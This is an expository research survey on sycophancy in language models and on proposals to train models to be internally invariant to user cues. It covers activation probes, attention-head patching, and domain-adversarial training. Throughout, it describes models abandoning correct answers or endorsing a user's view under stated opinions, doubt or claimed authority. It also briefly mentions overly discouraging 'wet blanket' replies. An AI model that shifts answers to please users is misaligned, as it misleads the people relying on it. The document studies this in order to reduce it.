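# Training language models to be internally invariant to user cues as a defence against sycophancy

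## What sycophancy is and three ways a model can ignore a user cue

In research on large language models, sycophancy means that a model shifts its answers towards what the user believes or wants by more than the user's statement justifies. Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers tune the models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. One proposed remedy is to train the model until its internal computations are the same whether or not the user has voiced an opinion.

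Researchers have measured quite different things under the name of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with factual errors, approving of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, supporting the user's existing politics, and failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. A causal definition is narrower. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue that calling an answer sycophantic means claiming that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) conclude that agreement is not sycophancy if the model would have given that answer anyway.

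Correctness can substitute for this test when the model starts out right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, take questions that a model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion, and count it as sycophantic agreement when the model then echoes a user's false claim. But correctness gives no guidance when the model starts out wrong and a user's bare assertion happens to be right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, would judge the change by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess is sometimes true. This is why the definition includes the words "beyond what the user's statement justifies". Applying it still requires deciding how much a plain "I think it's A" justifies, and there is no formula for that.

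### One question in four versions

A user cue is text in the prompt that reveals the user's opinion, preferred answer, identity or status. An example question is "Which has caused more deaths per unit of electricity generated? (A) Nuclear power. (B) Coal." The correct answer is B, by a wide margin. The clean prompt contains only this question, and each cued prompt puts one cue before it.

| Version | Text before the question |
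|---|---|
| Clean | none |
| Suggested answer | "I believe the answer is A." |
| Political identity | "I have voted Green all my life." |
| Claimed expertise | "I have taught energy engineering for twenty years, and I believe the answer is A." |

The Green voter names no option, so this cue can sway a model only if the model itself connects Green politics with opposition to nuclear power. The engineer's version is the hardest to judge, because a user's claim can be evidence, especially when the user is an expert. The question itself is identical in all four versions.

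Such cues sway some current models much more than others. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models thirty times per topic whether an everyday choice was good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a fresh conversation, the user then expressed the opposite preference without giving an argument. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict in 5.3% of cases, and the small open model Mistral 7B did so in 55.7%. All eight closed models stayed at or below 17.5%, and more capable models reversed less often. Some of these reversals may be reasonable. A user's preference does bear on whether a choice is good for them, and reversal rates were highest for education (39%) and lowest for the environment (7%).

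Capable models can still be easily swayed on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these figures measure how often the models followed the user, not how often they were wrong.

Bhalla and Gligorić measure sycophancy without relying on correct answers. They push a model towards a stance and then away from it, and take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which it adopts the stance in the two cases. A score of zero means the push makes no difference. On moral disputes from Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, so it adopted the stance about 1.3 times as often when pushed towards it as when pushed away. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about 3.3 times as often. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored just below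 zero, so it adopted the stance slightly less often when pushed towards it.

### Tokens, layers and probes

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. These vectors are the model's activations. The running vector that the layers read from and add to is the residual stream. Writing h(ℓ) for a token's vector as it enters layer ℓ, Vennemeyer and colleagues set out one layer's work in two steps:

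h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + Attn(LN(h(ℓ)))

h(ℓ+1) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(LN(h′(ℓ)))

LN rescales the vector. Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. If a cue comes before the example question, attention can carry information from the cue to every token of the question. It can also carry that information to every token of the answer, because the model generates the answer one token at a time with the whole prompt in context.

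A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the user's opinion, from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If a probe beats chance, the activations contain information about the property, but the model's answer may not depend on it.

Hassani and colleagues test for dependence by swapping activations between matched prompts. If putting clean-prompt activations into the cued run removes the shift in the answer, the replaced part was necessary for the shift. If putting cued-prompt activations into the clean run produces the shift, that part was sufficient.

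### Output, statistical and paired invariance

"The model ignores the cue" can mean at least three things. Let x be the clean prompt, x+c the same prompt with cue c, and h(x, ℓ, t) the activation at layer ℓ on token t.

**Output invariance** holds when the model gives the same answers with and without the cue. In its strict form, for every possible answer y:

P(y | x+c) = P(y | x)

**Statistical invariance** holds when, across all prompts, activations are independent of the cue. With C for the cue and h for an activation drawn from the whole collection of prompts:

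P(h | C = c) = P(h) for every c

No probe of any kind can then recover the cue from h.

**Paired invariance** holds when, for each question separately, the activations on the cued prompt equal those on the clean prompt, at every layer and on every token that the comparison covers:

h(x+c, ℓ, t) = h(x, ℓ, t)

Output invariance is a matter of degree. Hassani and colleagues measure it with the "belief push", which is how much the cue changes the model's margin. The margin is the model's raw score for the option the user favours minus its score for the other option. Suppose a model without the cue scores nuclear power (A) at 1.0 and coal (B) at 3.0, a margin of −2. After the user says "I believe the answer is A", the scores are 2.5 and 3.0, a margin of −0.5. The belief push is 1.5. The model still answers B, but it might switch to A if the user were slightly firmer. Counting changed answers would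 miss this shift. An average belief push of zero can also mislead, because the cue may raise the margin on some questions and lower it on others.

A model's activations can also encode the cue perfectly even when its belief push is exactly zero on every question. One direction in the activation vector might encode "this user thinks A" while the answer depends only on other directions. This need not be a defect, since a model has to represent the user's opinion to answer questions like "what did I just say I believed?"

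The difference between statistical and paired invariance is easier to miss, and it depends on how the experimenter assigns the cues. Suppose A is correct for fifty of a hundred questions like the example, B is correct for the other fifty, and the user always suggests the wrong option. Suppose also that an activation records only which option the model leans towards.

- A model gives in to the user on half of each fifty. When the user says A, it leans to A 25 times and to B 25 times, and the same when the user says B. The lean therefore carries no information about the suggestion, and a probe does no better than chance. Statistical invariance holds, although the model has abandoned half of its correct answers.
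- Another model never gives in. It leans to B whenever the user says A, and to A whenever the user says B, so a probe can work out the suggestion every time from an activation that the cue never altered. Paired invariance holds and statistical invariance fails.

Choosing the suggested option at random, independently of the correct answer, fixes this. Paired invariance then implies statistical invariance on the matched tokens. Researchers often make the suggestion depend on the correct answer instead. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, for instance, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) created training pairs in which the user always prefers an incorrect answer. A probe for the suggested answer on such data would partly detect the correct one too.

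Paired invariance also has a limitation. It can't match activations on the cue's words, because they have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues match activations only on the text that ends both prompts, because they found that training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge. In the example, that text is the question. The tokens of "I believe the answer is A" come before it and still encode the suggestion, and the model can attend to them while it writes its answer.

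In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on cued prompts with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the edit. They attributed the remaining 14% to ordinary factual errors or to the model attending to the cue after it began to answer.

When they overwrote a single layer, layer 20, the figure was only 65%. An edit at one layer can fail because the cue can return by other routes. If the edit cleans only some tokens, attention in the next layer can copy the cue back from the others. If the edit only hides the cue from linear probes, a later feed-forward network may turn what remains back into a form that a linear probe can read. To keep the cue from later layers, the edit would have to remove it completely at every token, including those the model generates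 as it answers.

### The cue and the tendency to agree

Removing the cue means removing what the user said. Many interventions instead target a "sycophancy direction", a direction in activation space that tracks whether the model goes along with the user. Hassani and colleagues show that the directions for the cue and for sycophancy come from different subtractions. Contrastive activation addition, an established steering method, keeps the user's belief in the prompt and subtracts activations for a dissenting answer from activations for an agreeing one. In the example, this compares "I believe the answer is A" followed by answer A with the same sentence followed by answer B. The result isolates agreement, possibly mixed with the identity of the answer. Hassani and colleagues isolate the user's statement by holding the answer fixed and subtracting activations for the prompt without the belief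 from activations for the prompt with it.

Deleting the agreement direction can leave the statement "this user thinks A" fully readable inside the model. If the statement is deleted instead, the model keeps its tendency to agree but has no user opinion to agree with, so a cue that escapes deletion because its wording is unfamiliar may trigger the tendency again.

Sycophancy may not be a single tendency that can be deleted, either. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed one direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones. The cosine similarity between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. Praise of the user had its own direction throughout.

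They also report that adding one direction changes the corresponding behaviour and barely affects the others. This evidence is weaker than it sounds for the two kinds of agreement. When they increased agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims was already at its maximum, and when they decreased agreement with true claims, agreement with false claims was already near zero. Even if the two shared a mechanism, there was little room for the effect to be visible, so the argument depends more on the geometry.

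### The hypothesis and three tests

Irpan and colleagues hypothesise that a model can learn to ignore such cues if it is trained to match its own behaviour on the clean prompt. Applied to activations, the idea is that the model should give the same answer if its internal state after the cue is the same as it would have been without the cue.

The training target is the current model's own answer to the clean prompt, so nobody has to label correct answers. This means the method can be used on contested questions and personal advice, where no answer key exists. It also avoids training the model on an older model's outdated answers. But when the model's unaided answer is wrong and the user is right, the same training teaches the model to keep its wrong answer.

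Three tests apply to every attempt of this kind.

**Leakage is** recoverable information about an attribute that was supposedly removed. The amount measured depends on the probe, the layer and the tokens, and on whether the experimenter assigned cues at random. Leakage shows that the information is still available to later layers or later training, but it does not by itself show that a method has failed to change behaviour.

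**Capability loss** is any reduction in the model's useful abilities. Benchmark scores on questions without user cues measure part of it, but a model can keep those scores and still start ignoring useful suggestions from users. In the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, users swayed Opus 5 less than Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

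**Displaced behaviour** is an increase in a different failure as the measured one becomes less common. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may have separate causes, but a test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement.

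## How a stated opinion reaches the answer inside a model

Training a model to ignore a user cue internally can work only if training can change how the cue affects the answer inside the model. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from studies of open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions after a user named a wrong option.

### Plain opinions and claimed expertise

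In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models of roughly seven billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning 57 academic subjects. In the basic cued version, the user says "I believe the right answer is B", where B is one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

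Other versions added a claim of expertise at one of three levels, from beginner to professor. The level made little difference, with agreement varying by at most 4.4% within any one model. Changing the professor's statement from the third person ("they") to the first person ("I") had a larger effect, raising agreement in all seven models, by 13.6% on average.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, got the same result for claimed expertise with 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.02 between users who called themselves experts and users who said they were not. It depended more on how sure the user sounded and whom the user quoted. A wrong answer credited to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16. The largest drop, 0.29, came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What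 do we think the answer is?" This drop probably overstates the effect of a shared "we", since X is the literally correct reply to that question.

In other experiments, status did matter. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people of differing authority, and all three models deferred more to those with more authority. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters gave in more often to users' objections to their answers on economics questions when the users claimed to be experts in the field. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that who supposedly holds a belief (human experts, friends or other language models) can influence models more than the information in it.

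Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found authority effects partly because their questions were open to dispute. That can't be the whole explanation, because the medical and economics questions have answer keys too. Their own result for the quoted expert is also a kind of status effect. Saying only "I am an expert" seems to add little to the influence of an answer stated in a single short prompt, but authority can add a good deal when it belongs to a quoted source or backs an objection to what the model has just said. This pattern is a guess, because nobody has varied these factors together.

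Wang and colleagues explain their null result by arguing that models do not represent the user's expertise at all. Their evidence is activations from layer 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, where prompts from beginners, intermediates and professors form one overlapping cluster. But layer 32 is the model's last layer, where activations mostly reflect the upcoming answer. If expertise doesn't change the answer, the clusters should overlap there whether or not earlier layers represent expertise. The similarities also follow the claimed levels of expertise, since beginner prompts are closer to intermediate prompts (0.934) than to professor prompts (0.903).

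### Reading activations and swapping them

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the opinion takes effect. This technique applies the model's final readout to the vector at an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would choose if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first ten layers favour no option. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer takes the lead on the clean prompt, while the user's answer takes the lead on the cued prompt. The correct answer never builds a clear lead in the cued run, so the model does not seem to reach it first and then discard it. For authority cues, however, Joswin and colleagues describe a late layer that erases a correct answer already present.

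Activation patching can show which activations cause an answer, while the logit lens can only show when the answer becomes visible. It is the swap between matched prompts that Hassani and colleagues use to test for dependence. The experimenter saves the activations from a clean run, overwrites one part of a cued run, such as a single layer's vector at the last token, with the saved version, and lets the rest of the run continue.

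A common score for a patch is the share of the shift that it undoes. Let Δ be the model's raw score for its clean answer minus its score for the user's answer. Then:

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ cued) / (Δ clean − Δ cued)

For the question about nuclear power (A) and coal (B), Δ might be 2.0 on the clean prompt and −0.5 after the user says "I believe the answer is A". If patching one layer raises Δ to 1.5, it reverses 2.0 of the 2.5 drop, so the recovery is 2.0 / 2.5, or 0.8. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on Δ, and 1 means it completely undid the cue's effect.

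Wang and colleagues patched in both directions. Putting clean activations into the cued run cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and putting cued activations into the clean run raised it to 47%. These results are limited evidence about the route the opinion takes through the model, because they again patched at the very end (layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), where swapping activations comes close to swapping the answer itself.

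### Heads that carry the opinion

Patching can also be applied at a finer level, to individual attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current token's vector.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated the heads that bring in the user's opinion from those that fetch an answer. Besides the clean and cued prompts, the study used a third prompt that swapped the letters of the correct option and one wrong option. Like the cue, the swap changes the letter that the model outputs, but the swapped prompt contains no user opinion.

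They then patched the last token of the prompt, layer by layer, in Llama-3.1-8B. With the swapped letters, patching in clean activations restored the old letter only from layer 17 onwards, but with the opinion, it began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

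Two groups of heads account for this. "Opinion heads" in the earlier layers affect the outcome only when the prompt contains an opinion, and probes on their output can recover the user's answer but little about the correct one. "Answer retrieval heads" in the later layers do the same job in every prompt. In the energy example, the opinion heads carry "the user thinks A" to the last token, and the retrieval heads then fetch nuclear power instead of coal. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes this last step similarly, with a few heads copying whichever option they attend to and persuasion working mainly by redirecting their attention.

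Disabling a few opinion heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on clean prompts only slightly. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. The heads do more than copy a letter or a word. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Chen and colleagues found the same overlap on free-form trivia questions and in conversations where the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had given a right one.

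### A circuit that predates assistant training

Developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text, then teach it to act as an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and finally adjust its behaviour with preference training and reinforcement learning. If sycophancy comes from human raters who reward agreement, the mechanism that produces it might first appear in this last stage.

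Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found it much earlier. They used four cues that point to a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with the wrong label. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes that the cues had caused. Patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. When they left one cue type out of the search, the heads they found still reversed 60% to 98% of that cue's effects in the two models they checked.

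The researchers divide the heads into readers and writers. From the position where the answer begins, a reader usually attends most strongly to the letter that the cue names. A writer usually attends most strongly to something else, but patching it restores many correct answers, so the causal evidence is stronger for writers than for readers. The evidence that readers pass the cue to writers is weak. The letter also appears in the list of options, so a reader may attend to it because the model is already about to choose it. The researchers tested the path only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of randomly chosen heads nearby.

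To test whether assistant training had created these heads, the researchers replaced the heads' query and output weights in a tuned Llama with those from the base model. (The query weights help determine where a head attends, and the output weights shape what it adds to the vector.) This did not reduce how often the tuned model chose the cued answer, which was 80% of the test prompts before the change and 81% to 82% after it. The base models also followed cues. On questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B could answer in plain text, the base model followed the cue 75% of the time and the tuned one 58%. For OLMo-2, the rate was higher in the tuned model, at 43% compared with 33% in the base model.

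This revises a companion paper from July. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that alignment tuning largely creates the susceptibility, because four of five base models changed their answers less than 5% as often as their tuned versions. The comparison used the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Most base models rarely answer correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to lose. The October paper fine-tuned the Llama base model on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. The model then gave in to cues in chat format at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

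In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from models' behaviour. They scored every major checkpoint of three openly documented models on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

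Later training still matters. In the October paper by Gupta and colleagues, the final reinforcement-learning stage increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests. To locate the change, they swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after that stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved the cue's effect in each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. In the model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the six layers were 10 to 15, roughly where Chen and colleagues saw the opinion arrive. This is encouraging for invariance training because ordinary training can evidently strengthen a cue's effect by changing attention in a few layers, though the result doesn't show whether a consistency objective can weaken the effect in the same layers.

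The circuit accounts for much less of the shift outside multiple choice. When models answered trivia questions in their own words, patching it reversed 15.6% of the overturned answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the Llama figure was barely above the best random set. This is compatible with the overlap that Chen and colleagues report. Their comparison shows that the same heads rank highest in both formats, but it doesn't show how much of the shift those heads explain. Some of the circuit may also be general answer-selecting heads, which any cue would have to use. Llama's main writer is in layer 17, where retrieval begins.

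### Doubt without a suggested answer

A user who suggests no alternative can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

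Probes could distinguish sycophantic from steadfast replies almost anywhere in the model. In Gemma they reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the feed-forward layers. Genadi and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model, adding or subtracting a direction in its activations as it ran. Steering the feed-forward layers did little or made matters worse. Steering worked best on a small set of middle-layer attention heads, even though probes were more accurate elsewhere. Steering these heads, which attended disproportionately to the user's expression of doubt, lowered the rate of dropped answers to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. For Llama, telling the model to stay truthful worked nearly as well, raising accuracy after the challenge from 37.2% to 48.2%, compared with 49.3% with steering.

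The heads involved when a user expresses doubt only partly overlap with those that carry a stated opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced a proposed answer with "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the new ones encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Gupta and colleagues found more overlap. Patching their reader and writer heads reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in about 40% of their conversations, a scripted assistant reply after the challenge named another option, so they were not testing doubt alone.

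### One target or several

The same heads can carry different signals for different cues, because a head's output depends on its input. In the July paper, Gupta and colleagues computed a direction for each of several cue types by taking the average activations on questions where the model gave in to the cue and subtracting the average on questions where it resisted. The signal was strongest at 55% to 74% of the model's depth in all five tuned models. In Qwen, four of the cue types had similar directions (cosines of 0.72 to 0.85), but in Llama the same four were almost unrelated. Subtracting a cue's own direction corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors, far fewer than patching eight heads did.

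In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguish factual sycophancy, in which a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure, from opinion sycophancy, in which a model starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on the other, measuring performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

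| Model | Factual probe on opinion cases | Opinion probe on factual cases | Cosine between the two steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.87 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

Gemma has nearly one representation for opinion and factual sycophancy, while Llama has two largely separate ones. Steering Llama with two separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. The difference for factual sycophancy was small, 9% against 11%. Baez and colleagues took their activations from the end of the conversation, after the model had replied, so these directions describe giving in and don't establish that the two kinds of cue affect the answer through different mechanisms.

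In Yang and colleagues' study, different types of sycophancy also changed differently during training. Dropping a correct answer under challenge was most common in the base models and fell with supervised fine-tuning in all three families, for example from 78.4% to 60.5% in OLMo 3. Social sycophancy, such as validating the user or avoiding direct advice, rose at the same stage, from 52.9% to 83.9% in OLMo 3. These opposite changes suggest that no single mechanism with a single strength drives both types, but the benchmarks differ in too many respects to establish this.

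### Layers, tokens and cues to cover

For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence suggests applying the invariance objective to a range of layers starting at about layer 10. Starting at layer 17 would be too late because the opinion has reached the last token by then, and covering only the last layer would be little different from training on outputs. The range needs to be measured separately for other models. A broad band of layers is a safer target than a list of heads, because in Qwen-2.5-14B intervening on the best eight heads reversed only 44% of the overturned answers.

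The cue's position in the prompt limits what such an objective can match. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. These models process text from left to right, so a question placed before the cue has the same activations whether or not the cue follows, and matching them has no training effect. Only the tokens after the cue can differ, and these may be just a few formatting marks and the answer itself.

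Models that reason at length before answering pose a further difficulty. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) studied four small models of this kind, looking for the sentences in their reasoning that commit them to a user's wrong suggestion. In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model reasoned correctly for several sentences and then cited the tragedy as grounds for picking the user's answer. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted such commitments with only 55% to 68% accuracy, where 50% is chance. By the end of the committing sentence, accuracy was 73% to 78%. The cue may still be present in the prompt's activations, since the probes were used to predict the commitment and not to detect the user's opinion. Even so, an objective that stops at the last prompt token leaves out the reasoning, where much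 of the shift takes place.

Training on one wording of a suggested answer has a fair chance of carrying over to other wordings, because the same early heads handle them. Cues that express doubt without suggesting another answer need their own training examples, as do opinions on contested questions, at least in models like Llama. Quoted experts also belong in the training data because they move answers more than users' claims about themselves. Training that covers this route thoroughly has a drawback, because the same heads respond to correct suggestions. None of these patching experiments traced an identity cue such as "I have voted Green all my life".

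## Domain-adversarial training and the attributes it left recoverable

Researchers were training neural networks to ignore part of their input about a decade before anyone tried it against sycophancy. The best-known method is domain-adversarial training, which attaches an extra classifier to a network and trains the network to make that classifier fail. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled examples of one kind, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, must handle unlabelled examples of another kind, such as book reviews. They reasoned that a model is more likely to work on the second kind if it relies on features that look the same in both.

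### Gradient reversal step by step

The network has three parts. An encoder turns the input into a vector h, a task head predicts the label from h, and an adversary predicts from the same h which domain the input came from. With θf, θy and θd for the weights of the three parts, Ly for the task head's loss and Ld for the adversary's, the training objective is:

E(θf, θy, θd) = Ly(θf, θy) − λ Ld(θf, θd)

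Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the task head to reduce E, and the weights of the adversary to increase it. Because of the minus sign, the adversary raises E by predicting the domain better, and the encoder lowers E by making that prediction worse. λ sets how much removing domain information counts relative to the task.

One training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes h, and both classifiers make their predictions from it.
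2. The task head and the adversary each change their own weights to reduce their own loss.
3. Both losses send gradients back to the encoder. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a loss changes as the weights change.
4. The task gradient arrives unaltered, but the adversary's gradient first passes through a "gradient reversal layer", which flips its sign and scales it by λ.

With learning rate μ, the encoder's update is therefore:

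θf ← θf − μ (∂Ly/∂θf − λ ∂Ld/∂θf)

The reversal layer has no trainable weights and leaves h unchanged in the forward pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer, which was practical because it let ordinary training software run the adversarial training as a single optimisation.

Suppose the encoder's output h is a single number and the adversary computes the probability of domain 1 as σ(2h), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For an input from domain 1 with h = 1, the adversary gives the right domain a probability of 0.88. The gradient of its loss with respect to h is −0.24, so ordinary training would raise h and make the domain easier to predict. Domain-adversarial training flips the gradient's sign, so the encoder lowers h instead. At h = 0 the probability is 0.5, and the adversary is guessing.

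But at h = 0 the gradient is −1, about four times as strong as before, so the encoder pushes h below zero. If inputs from the other domain move the opposite way, the adversary soon gets nearly every case wrong, even though h still separates the two domains equally well, with the signs swapped. At h = 3, where the domain is obvious, the gradient is only −0.005. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that gradient reversal worked less well in language models than alternating between training the classifier and changing the model, and suggests this is because the encoder gets its weakest push where the attribute is easiest to read.

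### The same loss for a chat model

To use the method against sycophancy, the adversary would predict the user's opinion. In the question about nuclear power (A) and coal (B), let c be the option that the user suggests and y the answer the model should give. The model has weights θ, and the adversary qφ reads the activation h(x+c, ℓ, t) at a chosen layer and token. The objective is then:

min over θ, max over φ: E[ −log Pθ(y | x+c) + λ log qφ(c | h(x+c, ℓ, t)) ]

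Here E is the average over training prompts. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer with the cue present. In the second term, the adversary learns to identify the user's suggestion from the model's activations, and the model learns activations that prevent this. The objective aims at statistical invariance, because it never compares a cued prompt with the same prompt without the cue.

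The adversary would have to read a token after the cue, such as the last one before the answer, because the cue's own tokens must still encode the user's words.

Nobody appears to have published a test of gradient reversal on user cues in a chat model, so evidence on the method has to come from studies of other attributes. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin and Fox, 2026) applies a related idea to outputs, using reinforcement learning with separate rewards for resisting social pressure and for staying faithful to the context provided. This training reduced sycophancy towards suggested answers by up to 17 points on an existing benchmark.

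### What a fresh classifier recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran the most instructive test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, where they tried to hide the race, gender and age of people who wrote tweets. They deleted emojis and mentions of other users from the tweets, then used two prediction tasks with no inherent link to these attributes. One was to predict whether the deleted emoji was positive or negative, and the other was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

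The race experiments used about 166,000 training tweets from a corpus that infers race from the tweeter's location and words, so the labels are proxies based on dialect. The gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over) experiments used 160,000 tweets from 436 users with manually assigned labels. Each dataset was balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The encoder was a small recurrent network, and the adversary had one hidden layer. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which looked like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, on its vectors. In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and data.

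| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarial encoder | Task accuracy, ordinary to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

Adversarial training eliminated more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the emoji task, but only about a sixth for gender. The attacker recovered race 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, so the result on the original data overstated how well the training had worked.

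Elazar and Goldberg tried several remedies:

- **A larger adversary.** Widening the hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender and age but not with race in the emoji task.
- **A larger λ.** This sometimes helped, but at λ = 5 the emoji classifier was no better than guessing.
- **Several adversaries at once.** Five adversaries brought the recovery of race in the emoji task down to 54.8%, at the cost of another point of task accuracy. With ten, the main task could not be learned.
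- **Changes to the schedule or architecture.** Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding layers and adding dropout (random deletion of units during training) brought no further improvement.

No setting was best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely. Some of the remaining signal came from rare words. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed, and Elazar and Goldberg suspect that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them. If so, a chat model might learn to hide the cue "I believe the answer is A" but still encode the same cue when it is worded unusually.

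### Why a failed adversary proves little

An adversary's loss can show that information is present, but it can't show that it is absent. Let I(C; h) be the mutual information between the cue and the activation, which is zero only if they are independent, and let H(C) be the uncertainty about the cue before anyone looks at the activation. For any adversary with average log loss Ladv:

I(C; h) ≥ H(C) − Ladv

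With two equally likely suggestions, H(C) is log 2, which is also the loss of an adversary that always assigns 50% to each. A loss of log 2 therefore shows only that the activation carries at least zero information about the suggestion, which is true of any activation. The attacker's 56.0% is also a lower bound, and another classifier might have recovered more.

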